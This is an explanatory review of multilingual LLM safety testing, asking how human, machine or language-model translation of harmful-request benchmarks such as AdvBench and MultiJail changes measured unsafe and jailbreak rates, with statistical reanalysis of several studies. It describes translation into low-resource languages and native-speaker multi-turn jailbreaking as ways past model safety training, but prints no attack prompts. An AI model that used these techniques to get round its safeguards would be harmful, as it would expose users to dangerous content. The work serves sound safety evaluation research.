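# How the choice of human, machine or language-model translation changes measured unsafe rates

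## What is being compared, and how is an unsafe rate measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. To check how well that training works, testers send the model a list of harmful requests, label every reply, and report the share that are unsafe. The standard lists are in English, so to test a model in a language such as Bengali or Zulu, testers usually translate an English list rather than write a new one. The translator may be a person fluent in both languages, a translation program such as Google Translate, or a general-purpose language model.

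The measured unsafe rate can depend partly on the choice of translator, because a poor translation can make a harmful request harmless, or leave it harmful but phrased so oddly that the model's safety training fails to catch it.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful English instructions. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English. After Google Translate had translated them into four low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text for a model to learn from, the combined rate was 79%. The test used no other translator, so its results can't be used to tell how much of the increase came from GPT-4 and how much from the translations.

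### One request on its way through the test

AdvBench includes a request for a letter that makes false accusations to somebody's employer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this and 49 other AdvBench requests on three small open models. It used a Google Translate library to translate each English request (the source prompt) into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then sent the translations to the target model, the model whose safety is under test. The target model's response was translated back into English (back-translation), and a judge decided whether it counted as a successful attack.

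For the target model Vicuna-7B, the English text at the end of this chain was a single sentence restating the request. The model had most likely treated the foreign sentence as text to translate. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases counts this response as a success because it contains none, but a judge that requires specific, convincing help does not. Across all requests and models, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language-model judge using the stricter criterion.

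Back-translation is optional, since a judge who reads Zulu can label a Zulu response directly. Many teams do it anyway, even when people translated the prompts. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hired native speakers to translate their test set, MultiJail, and then used Google Translate to translate the responses into English for GPT-4 to judge.

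### The translators

A human translator reads the whole request, works out what the writer wants, and expresses that in the other language. Deng and colleagues had translators render 315 English prompts in nine languages and told them to preserve the original meaning. A separate group of native speakers checked a random subset, and the target pass rate was above 97%. Translators must still use judgement to preserve meaning. One may replace English slang with local slang while another translates it literally, so the target model receives a different prompt from each.

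A machine translation system is a neural network trained on a very large number of sentence pairs with the same content in two languages. It encodes the source sentence as numbers and generates the translation piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. It gets no instructions about what to preserve and relies on what it learned from the sentence pairs. Where those are few, it tends to translate rare and technical words less well. It isn't trained to refuse, so it translates a harmful request much as it would any other text. It is also cheap. Yong and colleagues put Google's price in 2023 at two US cents per 1,000 characters. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a whole six-language test on a consumer computer in about two hours with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages.

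An LLM translator is a general-purpose model given an instruction to translate, followed by the text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o this way to prepare training data. The instruction can specify what to keep, such as tone, slang or a technical term, which a dedicated translation system usually does not allow. But the model may have had safety training, and may refuse to translate the text or soften its wording.

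In post-editing, a person corrects a draft translation written by a machine translation system or an LLM. The editor is as responsible for preserving the meaning as a translator who starts from scratch, but the result tends to stay close to the draft because editors correct errors and often leave wording that is odd but not wrong.

Spot-checking estimates how many translations are faulty, but unlike post-editing, it leaves the faulty ones outside the sample uncorrected. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a human annotator proofread 100 randomly chosen prompts from a Google Translate set and agreed with about 97% of them. For *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), researchers also rated random samples of 100.

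### From labels to a rate

Deng and colleagues sort responses under three labels. A safe response declines the request or contains nothing harmful. An unsafe response contains harmful content or directly answers the harmful request. An invalid response is incoherent or has nothing to do with the question. If a test yields N responses, of which U are unsafe, I are invalid and R are refusals, then:

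- unsafe rate = U / N
- invalid rate = I / N
- refusal rate = R / N

The three need not add up to 100%, because a model can also reply harmlessly without refusing. Studies also define their categories differently. Yong and colleagues use the labels BYPASS, REJECT and UNCLEAR, and they would label a reply UNCLEAR if it only explained what a virus is when the request was to release one. Under Deng and colleagues' definitions, the same reply could count as safe.

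The denominator matters more than it may seem. In an invented example, two translators each translate the same 100 source prompts, the same target model answers each translation once, and every safe reply is a refusal.

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 20 | 24 |
| Refusals | 50 | 66 |
| Invalid responses | 30 | 10 |
| Unsafe, out of all responses | 20% | 24% |
| Unsafe, out of valid responses only | 28.6% | 26.7% |
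| Unsafe plus invalid, out of all responses | 50% | 34% |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but whether A's or B's translations have the higher unsafe rate depends on how invalid responses are counted. B's rate is higher as a share of all responses. A's is higher when invalid responses are excluded, and much higher when they count as successes for the attacker.

Qin and colleagues use the last of these rules. They report an attack success rate of 63.81% for one of their retrained models on MultiJail in Swahili, made up of 57.14% invalid responses and 6.67% unsafe ones. If only unsafe responses counted, the rate would be 6.67% of all responses, or 15.6% of valid ones.

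When comparing translators, dividing the number of unsafe responses by all responses is the best default, provided the invalid rate is reported too. The valid responses come from a different set of prompts under each translator, so rates computed only on valid responses compare the translators on different prompts.

Differences between rates need the same care, because they can be given in percentage points or as relative changes. Deng and colleagues also ran MultiJail with a well-known jailbreak instruction (text meant to make the model ignore its safety rules) attached to each prompt. GPT-4's unsafe rate was then 28.25% in English and averaged 40.71% across the other nine languages. The gap is 12.46 percentage points, or a relative increase of 44% over the English rate. The paper calls it a "12.46% increase", and readers can tell that this means percentage points only by checking the two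 rates.

When the starting rate is low, a small absolute change can be a large relative one. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 complied with 0.96% of instructions in English and 2.31% in Ukrainian. The rate more than doubled, but the difference was seven instructions out of 520. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) puts the gap between human and machine translations of MultiJail prompts at "less than 5% in ASR" (attack success rate), which is hard to interpret without knowing the two rates.

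### Scores for the translation itself

Translation research has its own measures of quality, and safety researchers borrow them.

- BLEU counts how many of a translation's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation. It marks down translations that are too short.
- chrF does much the same with short runs of characters, which suits languages such as Zulu that pack a good deal of grammar into one word.
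- BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to the words, so a synonym earns credit.
- COMET is a neural network trained on past human ratings. It usually takes the source, the translation and a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give.
- Quality estimation predicts quality from the source and the translation alone. It is useful where no reference exists, which is the usual position with harmful prompts in a low-resource language.
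- Human ratings come from bilingual readers, who score each translation on a scale or mark its errors and weight them by severity.

None of these measures whether the harmful intent survived translation. If a ten-word request matches the reference except for a wrong fifth word, its BLEU score is about 66 out of 100, which is high. It would score the same if the fifth word were a good synonym. In a harmful prompt, the harm may depend entirely on that one word. Yong and colleagues report that GPT-4 mistook the "script" in a request about hacking for a theatre script.

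BERTScore and COMET handle synonyms better, but both still give a single score for overall closeness and don't single out the word that makes the request dangerous. They can also err in the other direction, because clumsy grammar lowers the score of a prompt whose purpose the target model may still interpret correctly. Human raters could judge whether the intent survived, but the standard scales cover accuracy and fluency, so a study would have to ask about intent separately.

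The scores do have uses. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) correlates them with jailbreak success. Gaikwad used chrF to compare two translators' versions of each prompt, and found that requiring agreement above 0.3 changed the unsafe rates by at most 2.4 points. This is some evidence that erratic translations didn't distort the rates much, though the check would miss a noun that both translators got wrong in the same way.

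### Why everything except the translator has to stay the same

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that depends on the requests, the test conditions and the definition of success. If any of these differs between two tests, the rates estimate different quantities. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

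A fair comparison of translators uses the same source prompts, the same target model and settings, the same number of attempts, and the same judge and back-translation. Differences in these other factors can have a large effect on the unsafe rate. Using identical human translations into Bengali, Deng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 28.25% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4.

In their paper, ChatGPT's unsafe rate in low-resource languages averaged about 55% in a pilot with Google Translate and 14.92% in the main test with human translations. This difference does not isolate the effect of the translator, because the prompts and languages also changed. The pilot used 15 prompts written to get past safety mechanisms and covered ten low-resource languages, while the main test added 300 other prompts and covered three.

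Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4 each instruction once per language, with settings that minimise randomness, and labelled the back-translated responses by hand. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Language | Unsafe (BYPASS) | Refused (REJECT) | UNCLEAR | Unsafe, out of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 75.6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 48.8% |
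| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86.2% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 46.6% |
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% | 0.96% |

The combined figure of 79.04% counts an instruction as a success if any of the four languages worked, so the attacker gets four tries, compared with one in English. No single language reaches that rate, and the average across the four is 35.2%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, four tries would produce a combined rate of 84%, so repeated attempts alone account for most of the gap between 35% and 79%. Language still has a very large effect, with an unsafe rate of 53% for Zulu alone and 1% for English.

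Later work sometimes mixes the two kinds of figure. Gaikwad found 35 unsafe responses to 375 non-English prompts (9.3%) for Llama-3.1-8B, and describes the drop from 79% as consistent with two more years of safety training. But the 9.3% is a one-try rate, and the 79% is not. The one-try rates are close in the two languages the studies share: 13.27% in the earlier study and 10.7% in Gaikwad's for Bengali, and 6.54% and 9.3% for Hindi. Even these pairs can't show how Google Translate compares with NLLB, because the prompts, the target model and the judge changed along with the translator.

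Translation errors may explain some of the responses in the UNCLEAR column. Two thirds of the Hmong responses were neither help nor refusal, and often GPT-4 just identified the language or translated the request into English. The cause may be poor Hmong from either GPT-4 or Google Translate. Fluent Hmong prompts might have turned those responses into refusals or harmful answers, so the unsafe rate could have been very different. The BYPASS column is also open to dispute. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent. Yong and colleagues say they did not determine whether mistranslation or weak generation caused the unclear responses, and they ask for follow-up studies with human translations or with prompts written by speakers of these languages.

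## Do human and machine translations of the same prompts give different unsafe rates?

Two published tests compared human and machine translations of the same harmful prompts in single-turn use, where the target model receives one message and gives one response. In both, the average or per-language unsafe rates differed by no more than about five percentage points, and machine translation usually had the slightly higher rate. Neither paper reports a significance test. Both use the same set of human translations, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies.

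### The MultiJail comparison

The older comparison is a short side experiment in the paper that introduced MultiJail. Deng and colleagues repeated their main test of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo-0613), with GPT-4 as the judge, but replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations of the same 315 prompts in the same nine languages. They don't name the translation system used here, though they used Google Translate elsewhere in the paper.

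ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 10.19% with the human translations and 11.15% with the machine translations, an increase of 0.96 percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms. Each version of the test had 315 × 9 = 2,835 prompts, so the rates correspond to 289 and 316 unsafe responses.

The paper gives results for each language for the human translations in an appendix, but only an average and a chart for the machine translations. The table below shows the results for the human translations, with counts calculated from the published rates. The last column gives averages from three repeat runs on the same translations. In those runs, ChatGPT chose at random among the likelier next words, whereas in the main test it always chose the most likely one.

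| Language | Unsafe responses (of 315) | Unsafe rate | Invalid rate | Unsafe rate, random word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 | 2.22% | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Italian | 9 | 2.86% | 0.32% | 2.75% |
| Vietnamese | 25 | 7.94% | 1.27% | 9.10% |
| Arabic | 19 | 6.03% | 0.32% | 6.88% |
| Korean | 31 | 9.84% | 1.59% | 9.84% |
| Thai | 57 | 18.10% | 2.54% | 20.95% |
| Bengali | 89 | 28.25% | 8.25% | 31.85% |
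| Swahili | 25 | 7.94% | 0.32% | 8.15% |
| Javanese | 27 | 8.57% | 11.43% | 9.42% |
| All nine | 289 | 10.19% | 2.89% | 11.44% |

Random word choice, a setting unrelated to translation, raised the average by 1.25 points, which is more than machine translation did. The translator may still have had an effect.

Thai and Bengali account for 146 of the 289 unsafe responses, just over half. The average could therefore barely change even if the rates for these two languages changed a lot. If machine translation had raised the Thai rate by 15 points, lowered the Bengali rate by 6 and left the other seven unchanged, the average would have risen by one point, about what Deng and colleagues found. An evaluator who tests only in Bengali can't tell from the average whether machine translation would raise or lower the unsafe rate.

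The paper also gives no invalid rate for the machine translations. With the human translations, 82 responses were invalid, 62 of them in Bengali and Javanese. The 27 extra unsafe responses could have replaced refusals or some of these invalid responses. If they replaced invalid responses, the machine translations would have been easier for ChatGPT to understand, and its tendency to refuse might not have changed.

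The comparison covers only plain prompts, without a jailbreak instruction attached. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the jailbreak instruction, which they had otherwise left in English. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the instruction in those languages. Google Translate may equally have garbled the instruction, which is long and unusual, and we can't separate the two explanations without a human translation of it.

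Deng and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need a native speaker because machine translation is good enough to get unsafe responses, and their numbers support this. An evaluator who wants to replace human translators with a machine needs a stronger result, that human and machine translations give nearly the same unsafe rate in each language tested.

### Is a gap of 27 responses more than chance?

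Each response to a human translation is paired with the response to the machine translation of the same prompt in the same language. Pairs with matching labels don't affect the gap in unsafe rates. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs whose labels differ.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the machine translation got an unsafe response, and c the number in which only the human translation did. Pairs with two unsafe responses count once in each total and cancel out, so b − c = 316 − 289 = 27. If the choice of translator makes no difference, a changed pair is equally likely to fall into b or c, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

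χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance. Here the numerator is 27² = 729, so the gap is significant only if b + c is below 729 / 3.84, or about 190.

Deng and colleagues don't report b + c. It could range from 27, if every prompt that got an unsafe response in the human version also got one in the machine version, to 605, if no prompt got one in both. The table shows four possible values. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the translator made no difference.

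| Pairs whose label changed (b + c) | Unsafe with machine only (b) | Unsafe with human only (c) | Unsafe with both | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 64 | 37 | 252 | 7.22 | 0.007 |
| 189 | 108 | 81 | 208 | 3.86 | 0.0495 |
| 301 | 164 | 137 | 152 | 2.42 | 0.12 |
| 605 | 316 | 289 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.27 |

The gap is significant only if at least 208 of the 289 prompts (72%) that got unsafe responses in the human translation also got them in the machine translation.

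The three runs with random word choice give a rough idea of whether that is likely. The same human translations got slightly different numbers of unsafe responses in each run. For two independent runs, the variance of the difference between their counts equals the expected number of changed labels, so we can estimate that number from the variation between runs. The standard deviations that Deng and colleagues report for the nine languages imply about 170 changed labels out of 2,835.

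Sending ChatGPT the same text twice therefore changed roughly 170 labels. A new translation also changes the text, which would probably change more labels. But the main test didn't use random word choice, and without it a repeat run changes far fewer labels. I can only guess without the original labels, but b + c could easily have been above 190, in which case the gap was not significant.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true here because the same 315 English prompts appear in all nine languages. A prompt that ChatGPT only just refuses in Thai may also be only just refused in Vietnamese. If labels tend to change together across languages, the 2,835 pairs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would, and the cut-off is lower than 190. A reanalysis could avoid the problem by summing the differences across the nine languages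 for each English prompt and treating the 315 prompts as the independent units.

A large average effect is unlikely for this model and these nine languages. Even with 605 changed pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to +2.7 points, or somewhat wider after accounting for the repeated prompts. The published figures are not enough to rule out a large effect in any single language.

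### Amazon's comparison in four languages

The other direct comparison is in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, a paper by researchers at Amazon. The paper presents MM-ART, an automated system that converses with a target model and tries to draw out unsafe responses. MM-ART writes its messages in English and translates them with Amazon Translate, so the researchers checked whether human translation would have given different results.

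For 178 of MultiJail's 315 prompts, the MM-ART study compared the human translations with Amazon Translate's versions in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. It counted only the response to the first message, because MM-ART machine-translates all later messages and these could hide the effect of the first. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses in English; using Llama Guard 3 as the judge gave overall unsafe rates four to five times lower.

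In Italian, Arabic and Thai, human and machine translations had similar attack success rates, with machine translation slightly higher in most cases. In Bengali, machine translation had the lower rate, and the difference was more noticeable, though at most five points. The researchers suggest that Amazon Translate missed some of the subtleties of Bengali. They conclude that machine translation is a workable basis for MM-ART. The rates appear only in a bar chart.

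The direction of the differences is weak evidence. Even if machine translation gave the higher rate in all three of the other languages, chance alone would make it higher in at least three of the four languages 31% of the time, assuming each language was equally likely to go either way.

### How large a difference could the Amazon test have missed?

With 178 prompts and four models, there are 712 responses per translator in each language. The paper doesn't report how often a label changed between the human and machine versions of a prompt, or how similarly the change of translation affected the four models. The precision of the measured difference in unsafe rates depends on both. The effective number of separate pairs ranges from 178, if all four models are always affected in the same way, to 712, if each is affected independently.

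When the difference is small, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(d / n), where d is the share of pairs whose label changed and n is the number of independent pairs. The table uses an assumed unsafe rate of 25%, close to the 25.5% that the Amazon researchers report for first responses to the Arabic MultiJail prompts, averaged over the paper's six models.

| Share of pairs whose label changed | Models react independently (n = 712) | Models react identically (n = 178) |
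|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| 20% | ±3.3 points | ±6.6 points |
| 37.5% | ±4.5 points | ±9.0 points |

The last row is the case in which the label under one translation is no guide to the label under the other.

Suppose the Bengali unsafe rate was four points lower with machine translation than with human translation, with a margin of ±4.5 points. The true difference could then be anything from 8.5 points lower to half a point higher. That range includes no effect, but it also includes machine-translated prompts producing a third fewer unsafe responses than human-translated ones.

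So a difference of "under five points" doesn't establish that the translators are interchangeable. To show that, a researcher has to decide in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Even if the two observed rates were identical, only the smallest margin in the table would fit within a limit of three points.

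The Amazon researchers also cite Deng and colleagues as showing that automatic translation "doesn't significantly affect" the effectiveness or quality of attacks. Deng and colleagues neither tested the difference for significance nor measured the quality of the machine translations, but readers of the later paper could easily believe the claim is based on a statistical test.

Both studies also use MultiJail's human translations, so if a native speaker mistranslated a Thai or Bengali prompt in 2023, the error can appear in both comparisons.

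### Errors in the human translations

Native speakers rated all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations on a scale from 1 to 5 for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have notable problems, 11% in total. One of these turned a phrase about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it.

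Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% in their own spot check. If only the 40 worst translations count as failures, the pass rate is 95.8%, so the two findings are closer than they look. Only one person rated each language, and another speaker might have judged some translations differently. Still, human translation is an imperfect reference, so when the human and machine versions of a prompt get different responses, the machine version isn't necessarily the faulty one.

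Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the native speakers' ratings of translation quality and how safely models responded. The rank correlation was 0.052 (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). Automatic quality scores correlated slightly more strongly with safety, at about 0.11 to 0.21.

They then looked for prompts that were much less safe in one language than expected. Their statistical model predicts the chance of a safe response from the safety of the target model, the difficulty of the prompt in English and the overall difficulty of the language. The remainder is specific to that prompt in that language. Among the 50 translations with the most extreme remainders, six were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

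Serious errors therefore seem to matter for a few prompts without changing the overall rate much. If all six severe mistranslations had turned a safe label into an unsafe one, the unsafe rate across the 945 prompts would have risen by 0.6 percentage points. If all 40 of the worst translations had done so, it would have risen by 4.2 points. Deng and colleagues and the Amazon researchers found gaps of the size one would expect if the machine translations contained a similar number of serious errors.

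The near-zero correlation doesn't show much more than that. Nearly nine in ten of the translations were good, so the sample is a poor guide to what happens when most translations are bad. The choice of prompts could also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts with the largest language-specific gaps were more often about theft, property crime and weapons. The Amazon subset's categories include weapons but not theft.

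### Results on newer models

The target models in the two comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. Several later studies have used MultiJail's human translations on newer models, but to compare languages, models or training methods. Qin and colleagues, for example, used them to evaluate a way of retraining models. Because these studies used only human translations, their results can't show what difference machine translation would have made. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* does compare human with automatic translation, but in multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't repeat either of the single-turn tests.

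The newer results still show how much unsafe rates vary between languages when people do the translating. In the original MultiJail test, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 4.34% in the three high-resource languages and 14.92% in the three low-resource ones. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated MultiJail on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The average unsafe rate was 22.2% in high-resource languages, which this time included English, and 24.5% in low-resource languages.

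Lee and colleagues describe the gap as largely closed for frontier models and give a p-value of 0.24 for the 2.3-point difference. That p-value is puzzling because, with 81,900 responses, a 2.3-point difference would be far larger than chance would explain if the test counted each response separately. The test may have compared something coarser, such as averages for each model.

The difference between low- and high-resource languages varied by model. It was within one point for GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was also in the Amazon comparison.

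Zhang and colleagues found that the usual pattern can reverse, with the highest unsafe rate in English. This happened in 22 of the 61 configurations they tested, where a configuration is a combination of a model and its sampling settings. It also happened in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a test set produced using Google Translate, which suggests that the reversal doesn't depend on human translations. This isn't a comparison of human and machine translation, though, because XSafety has different prompts and the two groups of 22 configurations were not identical.

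A rerun of the MultiJail comparison would be more informative than the original if it used a model that responds about equally safely in every language when people translate the prompts. A large rise in that model's unsafe rate with machine translation would be easier to attribute to the translations. The rerun would also need to account for chance variation. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to every prompt and found that prompts in low-resource languages more often got a mixture of safe and unsafe responses.

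GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been less sensitive to the choice of translator than smaller models. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares Google Translate with another automatic translator. For Russian prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo had an attack success rate of 7.4% with both, while the small model Qwen3-4B had 13.2% with Google Translate and 23.8% with the other. Several rows in the results are identical for two target models, so the figures may contain a copying error.

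Until someone repeats the comparison on current models, evaluators have no good basis for assuming that machine translation either raises or lowers the unsafe rate. Gaikwad assumes that it lowers the rate, and so treats the unsafe rates from NLLB's translations as a lower bound. Gaikwad's reason is that, in another study, safety filters built around English did much worse on prompts that had been fully adapted to African languages. But that study concerns filters and cultural adaptation, and the direct comparisons of human and machine translation don't support the assumption, because machine translation usually had the higher rate. Among the languages Gaikwad tested, Bengali is the only one for which a published single-turn comparison reports which kind of translation had the higher rate. The machine-translated rate was lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

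## Do human translators find more unsafe behaviour in languages that machines translate poorly?

Translation systems have been trained on very little isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the choice of translator might matter more in those languages than it did in Italian or Thai. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Dylan Marx and Marcel Dunaiski got harmful responses in 59.84% of conversations run with Google Translate and in 75.82% of those led by native speakers. They conclude that translation quality determines whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language.

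But the native speakers did much more than translate, and the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so the study can't show how much the translator matters. It does give good reason to doubt that the models are safer in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English.

### How the study worked

Marx and Dunaiski used the multi-turn human jailbreak dataset (MHJ), which contains 537 English conversations in which people got a model to produce harmful content over several messages. They used Google Translate to put the messages into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu, then back into English. They compared the back-translations with the originals using BLEU, BERTScore and METEOR, a word-matching score that also counts synonyms and shared word stems as matches. To pass, a translation had to score at least one standard deviation above its language's average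 on all three. That left 55 conversations.

This filter removes most of the poor translations whose effect the study is meant to explain. If translation quality matters, the gap between Google Translate and a human translator should be smaller on these 55 conversations than on typical ones. The filter can also let bad translations through, because an English word that Google Translate leaves untranslated comes back unchanged and scores perfectly. The cut-offs were lower for the languages that Google Translate translates less well (for BLEU they ranged from 0.60 to 0.79), so the remaining translations still differed in quality between languages.

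In the automated test, a program sent seven models the messages from each conversation in sequence, regardless of how the models replied. The researchers used English back-translations to label the responses as harmful, harmless or unrelated.

The human test had three native speakers for each language, including English, except Kiswahili, which had one. Each speaker corrected Google Translate's version of the opening message, then wrote the messages themselves, with the first five English messages as a guide and a limit of ten. They were told to adapt to the model's responses. The conversation ended when the speaker judged a response harmful or reached the limit. The speakers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok.

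### The rate rose in English too

The last column below subtracts the change in English from the change in each other language.

| Language | Automated | Human-led | Change (points) | Change minus English change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 | n/a |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 | +4.72 |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 | −14.33 |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 | −2.67 |
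| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 | −3.01 |

The gap between the English and isiXhosa unsafe rates grew from 27.0 points with machine translation to 30.0 with translation by native speakers. The isiZulu gap grew from 23.6 to 26.3. If poor machine translation were holding down the isiXhosa rate, the gap should have shrunk. Only the Afrikaans rate rose more than the English rate, and Afrikaans had the best machine translations of the four languages, with an average BLEU of 0.67 against 0.48 for isiXhosa.

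The English unsafe rate also had less room to rise because it started at 73%. Native speakers cut the share of conversations that stayed harmless by more than half in English, from 27.3% to 12.0%, but by less than a quarter in isiXhosa, from 54.3% to 42.0%. Adjusting for the different starting points therefore makes the increases in isiXhosa and isiZulu look smaller relative to the increase in English.

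Something other than translation must have raised the English rate, and the most obvious candidate is the human testers' freedom to adapt. They could see a refusal and try another approach, whereas the automated messages came from conversations with other models and could reply to points the target model had never made. The testers also decided which responses were harmful, and they may have been quicker to call a response harmful than the researchers who labelled the automated test.

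The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of translation either, because the isiXhosa speakers may have differed from the English speakers in jailbreaking skill or in how strictly they labelled responses. With English as the control, the study no longer shows a benefit from human translation in the two languages where Marx and Dunaiski say it mattered most, but the result of −3 points doesn't show that isiXhosa speakers translate worse than Google Translate.

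### Seven models in one test, three in the other

The automated rates average over seven models, while the native speakers used three of them. Running 55 conversations on each of seven models gives 385 runs per language, and the five rates exactly match 280, 267, 240, 189 and 176 harmful conversations out of 385, which confirms that they cover all seven models. The models not included in the human test include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest harmful rate in four of the five languages, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the most easily jailbroken.

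A fairer comparison would use only the three shared models. The paper shows each model's rate in a bar chart, but its text gives the highest and lowest rates in each language, and the three shared models' rates must fall within that range.

In isiZulu, for example, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of harmful conversations (32 of 55) and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the lowest (12 of 55). The other five models had the remaining 145 harmful conversations between them. None of the five can have had more than 32, so Claude and DeepSeek had at most 64 together, and the three shared models had between 81 and 96 out of 165 (49.1% to 58.2%).

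The same calculation for the other languages gives the ranges below. It assumes that the native speakers used Grok-3-mini, the only Grok model in the automated test.

| Language | Automated, three shared models | Human-led | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.5% to 83.6% | 88.05% | +4.4 to +19.6 |
| Afrikaans | 63.6% to 75.8% | 89.39% | +13.6 to +25.8 |
| Kiswahili | 60.6% to 70.9% | 63.33% | −7.6 to +2.7 |
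| isiZulu | 49.1% to 58.2% | 61.74% | +3.6 to +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 41.2% to 58.2% | 58.02% | −0.2 to +16.8 |

On the shared models, the isiZulu rate still rose, but the isiXhosa rate may not have. After subtracting the English change, the isiZulu change could be anywhere from −16 to +8 points, and the isiXhosa change anywhere from −20 to +12. Kiswahili is the only language whose change relative to English is certain to be negative, as its rate either rose by less than the English rate or fell.

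Even this comparison doesn't use the same conversations on both sides. The speakers had limited time, and some completed only about ten of the 55 conversations per model. If those happened to be the easier ones, that alone would raise the human-led rate.

### Large differences between translators

Marx and Dunaiski report the lowest, highest and average harmful rates among the three speakers of each language. If the average is a simple mean, the middle rate can be calculated from these figures. The assumption fits well. For isiXhosa, for example, it gives a middle rate of 63.33%, which matches 19 out of 30.

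| Language | Lowest | Middle (calculated) | Highest | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.49% | 90.91% | 93.75% | 72.73% |
| Afrikaans | 86.67% | 90.48% | 91.03% | 69.35% |
| isiZulu | 29.17% | 77.27% | 78.79% | 49.09% |
| isiXhosa | 36.67% | 63.33% | 74.07% | 45.71% |

Two isiZulu speakers had unsafe rates close to 78%, and the third had 29%, well below the rate for Google Translate. The third speaker lowers the isiZulu average by 16 points. If we compare medians instead of averages, isiZulu gains 10 points more than English, which supports the paper's conclusion, but isiXhosa gains about half a point less than English. With three speakers per language, the answer for isiZulu depends on how we treat one of them.

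We also can't tell why that speaker's rate was so low. They may have translated less well, given up more easily, or used a stricter definition of harmful. English speakers' rates differed by 14 points without any translation, so differences in persuasion and labelling can be large.

If we treat the three isiZulu speakers as a sample of everyone who might have done the job, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from 0 to 100%. For isiXhosa, it runs from about 10% to 100%. The Afrikaans speakers agreed closely, and their interval of about 83% to 95% is well above the automated rate. The paper's significance test (χ² = 37.4, p < 0.001) treats each conversation as independent, which greatly overstates the evidence from 13 people.

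The Kiswahili result comes from one speaker and 30 conversations, of which 19 were harmful. Chance variation between conversations alone gives the harmful rate a 95% interval of about 46% to 78%, so the measured one-point rise could easily reflect a true rise or fall of about ten points.

Marx and Dunaiski also note that the most successful speaker in each language got unsafe responses at a much higher rate than the automated test did. But the highest of three varying rates will usually be above average even if human translation has no effect, so a fair comparison has to include the other two speakers.

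### Conflicting totals

The abstract gives the overall human-led rate as 75.82%, but the paper's conclusion gives it as 77.08%. The conclusion also reports larger increases, 28.6 points instead of 12.3 for isiXhosa and 30.6 instead of 12.7 for isiZulu.

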